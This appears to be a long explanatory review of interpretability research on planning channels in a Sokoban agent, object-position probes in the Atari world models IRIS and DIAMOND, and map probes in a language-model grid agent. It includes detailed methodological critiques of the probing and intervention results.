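| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's very next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern the team could recognise | 21 |

The first three groups together make up the 59 path channels. These take some care to read because some mark a move with negative activations and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The team found each channel's shift by trying every offset of up to two squares and keeping the best fit.

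Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering steps 10 to 50. This split helps explain what happens when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, which the probes' arrow maps left open. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel, and the matching short-term channel becomes active only after the first push is over.

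To check the labels, the researchers ran a probe in reverse, using linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the current objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the objects. For unlabelled channels, adding the future moves raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for the combined path channels, so some of them probably also carry part of the plan in a form nobody recognised.

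### Removing what a channel remembers

The researchers then tested whether the agent needs the plan stored in its path channels. They used a single-step cache ablation, which sets a channel's stored value to zero, then lets the network recompute the channel from the previous observation and the other channels. The channel ends up with fairly normal activations but can't carry anything over from earlier steps. Holding the channel at zero would be more disruptive because it would also remove what the channel computes at the current step.

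The agent normally solves 76.6% of the medium-difficulty levels used. The reported drops appear to be relative to that rate, and the last column converts them on this assumption.

| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | about 32% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% | about 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | about 69% |

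The middle row makes the comparison convincing because it controls for the number of channels. Ablating the 37 path channels has about four times the effect of ablating 37 others. But the ablation measures only how much a channel's memory matters. The 37 others include the eight next-action channels, which the network recomputes at each step, so wiping their memory should do little harm however important they are. The same goes for channels that mark targets, because targets are visible in every observation.

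The agent still solves a third of the levels with no memory in any path channel, which is a little surprising. It may rebuild a short plan within one step, or keep some of the plan in the cell state, the layer's other memory. The cell state seems to matter much less than the hidden state in this network. Replacing the cell state with its mean at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level.

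### Channel edits compared with probe edits

Next, the researchers edited channels according to each channel's label over 10,000 steps of play and counted how often the agent switched to a move they had chosen. An edit counts as successful if it works for any alternative move, so the results should be compared with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Box moves | Agent moves |
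|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe direction | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time. This confirms the channels' labels but is little evidence about planning, because these channels sit just before the layers that output the action.

The team concludes that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is plausible for the agent's own moves, where channel edits worked two and a half times as often as probe edits. It's too strong for boxes, where the probe direction redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases and so is causal by any ordinary standard. Channel edits did only 3.8 points better there, which is barely more than the combined margin of error.

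The two rows also come from different experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on hard levels in 2024, while the channel edits seem to have used medium levels. Fewer of the alternative moves would ruin a medium level, so the agent may be easier to redirect there. Neither row has a control with random edits of the same size. A cleaner comparison would be to fit a new probe to the 59 path channels alone and run all three kinds of edit on the same levels. If the argument about correlated channels is right, the restricted probe should do about as well as the hand-picked channels.

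### How the plan grows

More importantly, the channels make the filters readable. A filter from the "box right" channel back to itself is a 3 × 3 grid of weights. When the filters are averaged, one set has its largest weights where it copies an activation one square to the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Another set copies activations one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels.

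Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 6, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 5. Filters that respond to the image activate the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, just before the target. The first application of the plan extension kernels fills in squares 2 and 4, and the second fills in square 3 from both sides. Extending the path only forwards from the box would take four applications instead of two.

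Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn. Their weights are smaller, so the plan continues straight where it can. At a target or a wall, negative contributions from the image and the object channels cancel the activation that would spread past it, and the path stops. The kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game, including where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible.

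All of this is clearest in the averages. Most of the individual "box down" kernels the paper shows don't match the ideal pattern, though many look like shifted or slightly enlarged versions of it.

### How the network drops a bad path

The same kernels can also undo a path. When a path runs into a wall, the channel becomes strongly negative there, and the kernels that carried positive activation along the path carry negative activation back. In one 20 × 20 level, the path growing backwards from the target went up, turned, and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to the last junction and weakened the path there. The other branch then took over and led to the solution. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

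They repeated this intervention on plans from 512 levels, at moments when a square's activation fell by more than half next to a square with a negative activation. Replacing the negative value with the same positive value prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. These figures may overstate how often the negative value caused the fall, because a positive value feeds the neighbouring square through the extension kernels and could keep its activation up even if something else caused the fall. Setting the negative value to zero would have removed its effect without adding this support.

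Short-term channels for different directions also suppress each other on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, the channels for both directions were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the connections between the two directions were set to zero, both channels stayed active. The team had looked for this evidence of competing plans in 2024 but had not found it.

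Speed mostly decides which path the agent takes. A short path normally connects first because activation spreads only one square at a time. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. The test used a single hand-made level, but the result would be very odd if the network were comparing the lengths of the two routes. It would also have been hard to predict from a probe's accuracy.

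### Scaling the weights for larger boards

Although the agent trained on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls), it can solve some much bigger ones. It fails when the paths get long, because activations in the path channels fade as the plan extends. It solved zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 but none larger, and on a 40 × 40 level the path faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

If each extension passes on 90% of the activation, 12% is left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the signal no longer fades. The network's squashing functions keep it from growing without limit. With this change, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the 40 × 40 level.

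The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but the more detailed account in its appendix says the network succeeded at 1.2 and failed at 1.4. With the higher factor, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations changed chaotically. Stronger weights presumably sustain bad paths as well as good ones.

This is a useful repair, but it's only loose evidence for the plan extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the weights that act on the hidden state, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. They also needed a probe, because the agent's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards. For larger boards, they replaced these layers with a small linear probe that outputs the next action and agrees with the original layers 77.9% of the time.

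### Four more training runs

Hand labels for one network could reflect an accident of its training or patterns the labellers imagined. To look for the same structure in four networks trained from other random starting points, the team labelled channels automatically. They scored each channel by AUC, the probability that its activation is higher at a random square where a given move will happen than at a random square where it won't. Chance is 0.5, and a channel needed more than 0.95 to get a label. This is a linear probe with a single weight, so the method still uses probing, one channel at a time.

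On the original network, the method agreed only moderately with the hand labels for box and agent movement (an F1 of 73.7%). It found 38 such channels in that network and 28 to 36 in each of the others, with both short-term and long-term channels in every network. All the networks had similar plan extension kernels, and most had clear suppression between directions. This is good evidence that the architecture tends to learn the same solution to Sokoban. The paper reports no ablations or channel edits for the four extra networks, so the replication covers the form of the channels and weights but not their effect on behaviour.

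Even for the main network, the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### When one channel is enough

Whether single channels mean anything depends partly on the architecture. If one linear layer feeds directly into another, the individual channels aren't special, because we could replace two of them with their sum and difference, adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. A function that acts on each channel separately, such as ReLU, prevents this substitution. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but it leaves the sum and difference of the same pair, (0, 2), unchanged. The network's own channels are then special, and researchers say the layer has a privileged basis.

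The Sokoban network's ConvLSTM layers, which contain the path channels, apply squashing functions to each channel separately. The two convolutions that first process the image have no such function between or after them. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these convolutions' weights through to the next layer and interpreted the combined 9 × 9 filters instead of trying to read the convolutions' individual channels.

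Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units are fixed at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons, taken just after the elementwise function, than when they were outputs of the next matrix, which mixes the neurons.

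A privileged basis allows a channel to have one meaning but doesn't guarantee it. Sokoban is a favourable case because the agent has 96 channels for only eight directions, four for boxes and four for itself, and the convolutional layout represents position. Even so, 29 channels combine directions. One of them goes negative where a box will soon move down and positive where a box will move up or the agent will move down, so its value alone doesn't identify the move. Reading such a channel requires comparing it with others, as a probe direction does. The Heist agent's channels also seem to distinguish targets by their level of activation, so checking only which channel is active would miss that information.

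In late 2026, opinion in language model research moved towards interpreting single neurons. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But inneratom-ai (2026) showed in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The closest parallel to the Sokoban results is in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained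 classifiers but steered the models about as well as trained methods.

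## Object positions in learned Atari simulators and in a language-model agent

Researchers have also looked for object positions in two kinds of network that were not trained to play the game in question. One kind simulates Atari games so that an agent can practise without the real game. The other is a language model that navigates a grid written as text. Probes can recover object positions from both, but there is much less evidence that either network uses this information.

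### Simulators for an agent to practise in

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. An agent can plan or train on the predictions and so needs less real play. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a common design with two parts. An encoder turns the observations so far into a list of numbers z, and a dynamics function f predicts the next list from the current one and the action a:

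zₜ₊₁ ≈ f(zₜ, aₜ)

Zhang probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout (bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks) and Pong. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 frame into 16 tokens on a 4 × 4 grid, each chosen from 512 possible codes. A ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. It uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input to a small grid (the bottleneck) and then expands it. Skip connections link the shrinking stages to the expanding ones.

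Neither network chooses the agent's actions, so a representation of the ball counts as causally used if altering it changes the predicted frames correspondingly.

Zhang took 10,000 frames per game and read the true positions from the console's memory. For every layer and property, Zhang fitted a ridge regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers. Five times, Zhang fitted each probe on four fifths of the frames and scored it on the rest. The table gives R² for Breakout at the best layer.

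| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| IRIS, neural-network probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, neural-network probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

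In Pong, linear probes for the ball's position scored 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its screen has no bricks and fewer objects.

### Baselines that score below zero

The paddle scores don't show what the models learned, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position from the pixels. For the ball, the models seem to score much higher than the pixel baselines, but those baselines are suspicious because they are negative. Always guessing the mean would score 0, so a probe that scores −1.31 must have fit accidental patterns in its training frames that don't hold in new ones.

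A probe with this many weights can produce such scores even if its inputs carry no information about the target. If a regression without a penalty fits p weights to n cases of pure noise, its expected R² on new cases is about −p/(n − p − 1). A probe that reads 256 numbers for each of IRIS's 16 tokens has 4,096 weights, and four fifths of the frames is 8,000 cases, so the expected R² is about −4,096/3,903, or −1.05. Zhang's ridge penalty should make the score less negative, but the baseline scores look much like those from noise. The untrained model scores between −1.14 and −1.22 for every property, including the paddle, which is plainly visible in its input. Anand and colleagues, by contrast, could decode a good deal from an untrained network in their Atari study.

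A well-fitted linear probe on the pixels could probably find the ball much of the time. In a row of five dark pixels with a ball of brightness 1 on the fourth, weighting each pixel by its column number gives 1×0 + 2×0 + 3×0 + 4×1 + 5×0 = 4, the ball's column. This works wherever the background stays the same, though disappearing bricks would add errors. Choosing the penalty on held-out frames would raise the worst baselines to about 0 and might raise the pixel score well above 0. Until someone does this, the gap between −1.31 and 0.85 is not a reliable measure of what IRIS adds.

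A better comparison is within IRIS, where a linear probe on the part that compresses the frame already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. Zhang interprets this as a division of labour in which the first part locates objects and the transformer handles change over time. That may well be right, but probing for position can't confirm it. Probing for the ball's velocity would be a better test, because no single frame shows velocity. In three simple control tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that world models trained on pixels often estimated velocities inaccurately.

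### Good position scores in poor simulators

Even a fair position score is weak evidence of how well a world model predicts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in CartPole, where a cart must swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's transitions. Linear and nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1 while the reward fell, because the noise affected the predictions but not the encoding.

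Trained models also show a gap between probe accuracy and planning success. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Linear probes for the state score 0.89 or 0.90 on all four, but planning with them succeeds between 49% and 93% of the time. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), a position probe scored 0.99 throughout three training runs in which planning did worse than random actions. The cause was low-resolution test images that looked nearly right to a person but were far from the training images.

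Singh also found that probe scores for the same encoders ranged from 0.93 to 0.997 in the training logs. When Singh scored all the encoders on the same frames with the same procedure, their scores differed by at most 0.0006. The difference between IRIS's 0.85 and DIAMOND's 0.81 is therefore too small to rank the two models. Their layers also differ in size, so their probes have different numbers of weights.

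### Why larger edits have larger effects

Zhang also tested whether IRIS causally uses the probe directions when playing Breakout, by adding the probe direction, scaled to length α, to the activations in the sixth transformer layer. Zhang used KL divergence to measure how far each edit shifted the probability distribution over predicted tokens. The correlation between the size of the edit and the KL divergence was 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

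Almost any direction would give this correlation, so the result rules out little more than a direction with no effect at all. KL divergence is zero when there is no edit and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and it grows roughly with α² for small edits. If the effect were exactly proportional to α², edits of size 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give a correlation of 0.96 between size and effect, and many evenly spaced sizes would give √(15/16), or 0.97.

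Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, shifted a language model's activations along several kinds of direction and plotted KL divergence against the size of the shift. Random directions also changed the output, which is why the comparison is needed. The choice of random directions matters too, because those that matched the way real activations vary changed the output more than uniformly random ones. Features found by sparse autoencoders always had more effect than the uniformly random directions, but some had less than the matched ones. A probe direction in IRIS could likewise have more effect than uniformly random directions but no more than matched ones.

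The measure also doesn't show whether the edit has its intended effect. An edit of +α along the ball's direction should shift the predicted ball one way and an edit of −α the other, but KL divergence only measures how much the prediction changed. Turning the predicted tokens back into a frame and locating the ball would test the effect directly.

At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%, and 0.033 to a shift from 50% to about 63%. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. However, the two edits were matched only in length, so they may have changed the decoded positions by different amounts. An edit of length α changes the decoded position by α|w|, where |w| is the length of the probe's original weight vector. If |w| is 0.5 for one object and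 0.05 for the other, an edit of length 40 changes the first object's decoded position by 20 units and the second's by 2.

In the last test, Zhang replaced one token of the 4 × 4 grid at a time. Replacing the token that covered the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, with a KL divergence above 1. In Breakout, the effect of replacing a token had a correlation of about 0.56 with its distance from the ball. Taken literally, this means tokens farther from the ball mattered more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tokens containing objects are especially important.

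### Edits that must produce one particular future

In their study of two colliding objects, Liu and Chen set a much stricter test. Their world model has a hidden state of 192 numbers, and the edit has to make it predict one specific future:

1. Take 1,024 pairs of episodes that are identical up to one moment, at which one object's velocity differs along one axis.
2. Subtract the two hidden states in each pair, take the SVD of all the differences and keep the top four directions.
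3. Fit a regression that predicts how far to move along each direction, given the current state and the desired change in velocity.
4. In a new episode, add the resulting vector to the hidden state once.
5. Let the model run for 12 steps without observations or further edits, and compare its predictions with what the true simulator produces after that change in velocity.

Liu and Chen call the four directions a latent carrier. They ran the same test with no edit, a random edit of equal length, an edit meant for the other object, and an edit at the wrong time. To pass on a newly trained model, an edit had to succeed in at least 80% of cases in episodes with later contact and at least 80% in episodes without it. The intended edit passed on two of three models. On the third, it succeeded in 97% of cases with contact but only 71% without. The random edit passed on none of the three.

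The intended edit to an object's position met the accuracy requirement on all three development models, but so did the random edit and no edit at all. Without these controls, the position edit would have looked like a success. The controls probably met the requirement because the position changes were small. The largest was 0.20, and it stays at 0.20 until something collides, so an unedited model would be nearly right anyway. By comparison, the largest velocity change, 0.264, moves an object by about 0.79 over twelve steps of 0.25 time units each.

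The edit is applied along four directions, but Liu and Chen estimate that less than 3% of its influence remains within them after one step. The rest spreads through the other dimensions of the hidden state, so the edit's effect does not show that the model stores velocity in four numbers.

A good edit should also be selective, which Canby and colleagues use to mean that it leaves other facts unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, and Zhang's "selectivity gap" is the difference between nonlinear and linear scores.) Canby and colleagues combine selectivity S and completeness C into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S). Making no edit has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An edit with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

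Selectivity is a concern in Breakout because a competent player keeps the paddle near the ball. A probe for the ball's position may therefore partly track the paddle's, and an edit along the probe's direction would then move both. Canby and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in text by training their validation probes on examples in which the two properties were independent. For Breakout, one could choose frames in which the paddle's position doesn't predict the ball's, then check that editing the ball's represented position doesn't change the decoded position of the paddle.

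### When only a nonlinear probe finds the ball

In one of DIAMOND's expanding stages, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scores −0.27 and the neural-network probe scores 0.91. *LeWorldModel* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of such a gap, which is that a linear probe tests whether information is linearly accessible, while a nonlinear probe tests whether it is present but possibly entangled with other information. Entanglement can cause such a gap. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's exact state through a reversible nonlinear function, linear decoding became poor and nonlinear decoding stayed perfect.

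But a nonlinear probe can also compute some of the ball's position itself. The ball is visible in the frame, so a powerful enough probe could find it in the raw pixels, and Zhang gives no pixel baseline for the neural-network probes. The linear probe's score of −0.27 is also worse than it would get by ignoring its input, so some of the gap must come from a poor fit. In Pong, a linear probe on the same stage scores 0.95, so DIAMOND's architecture doesn't force this stage to encode the ball nonlinearly.

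### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question about an agent that is a language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The agent receives a grid of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares as text, with one token per square, and has to reach a goal one move at a time. It writes out some reasoning before each move.

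The researchers took activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the reasoning starts. These tokens are formatting markers that are the same for every grid, so any information about the map in their activations must have come from the grid's tokens through the attention layers. This makes them a better place to probe than a maze agent's first convolution, where the input already shows the cheese.

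Each probe receives the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. A linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

The linear probe could not have succeeded however the model encodes the map. Its score for class c is

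z_c = w_c·h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

Within one grid, h is the same for every square, so only the terms in x and y can distinguish the squares. Suppose the goal is at x = 3 in some row, with open floor at x = 2 and x = 4. The probe labels all three squares correctly only if its score for "open" minus its score for "goal" is positive at 2, negative at 3 and positive at 4. But this difference is linear in x, so if it is positive at 2 and 4, it is also positive at 3. The probe therefore mislabels at least one of these squares, even if two of the numbers in h are the goal's coordinates.

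A nonlinear probe can compare the coordinates in h with x and y, which may account for much of its advantage. A fairer linear probe would have separate weights for each square, as the Othello probes did. The study's probes for the distance to the goal fit this explanation. They need no coordinates as input, and the linear probe does as well as the nonlinear one or better (an R² of 0.42 against 0.40 before the reasoning, and 0.47 against 0.36 after it).

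The 70% also needs a baseline. If the outer ring of squares is always wall, as in the example grids, a probe can correctly label 40 of the 121 squares in an 11 × 11 grid from the coordinates alone. If 60% of the remaining squares are open, labelling all of those "open" brings its overall accuracy to about 73%. Arghal and colleagues don't report a probe that receives only the coordinates.

The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. The nonlinear probe's most probable square for each is off by fewer than two steps on average, even on 15 × 15 grids. Always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps if every square inside the outer wall were equally likely. So the network does gather rough positions at the end of the prompt. It is unclear whether a suitable linear probe could read them, or whether the nonlinear probe's hidden layer has to compute them from more scattered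 information.

Varying the size of the probe is one way to test whether it is solving the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues did this for a different target, the agent's next ten moves. They compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that larger ones should do better if the decoder were solving the maze. The two-layer decoder did best overall, correctly predicting the first move 66% of the time from activations after the reasoning. This counts somewhat against the idea that the decoder solves the maze, but with only 3,000 training examples, the four-layer decoder may have overfitted.

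### Whether the agent follows the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But where the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so many mistakes would count as optimal even on an arbitrary map. Checking the same moves against a map decoded from a different grid would show how many. The agent's moves also fit the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% of them optimal on the true grid.

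The interventions provide no evidence that the model uses the object positions at the places where the probes work. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in the prompt so that a different move became correct, then inserted the resulting activations into a run on the original grid. Inserting them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Inserting them at all layers changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

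Arghal and colleagues infer that the information is spread across layers. The all-layer result is weak evidence for this, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The failures at the end of the prompt also have a simpler explanation. The model can still attend to the unedited grid while it writes its reasoning, so it doesn't need the copy that the probe reads. Blocking attention to the grid's tokens once the reasoning begins would test whether the model can use that copy.
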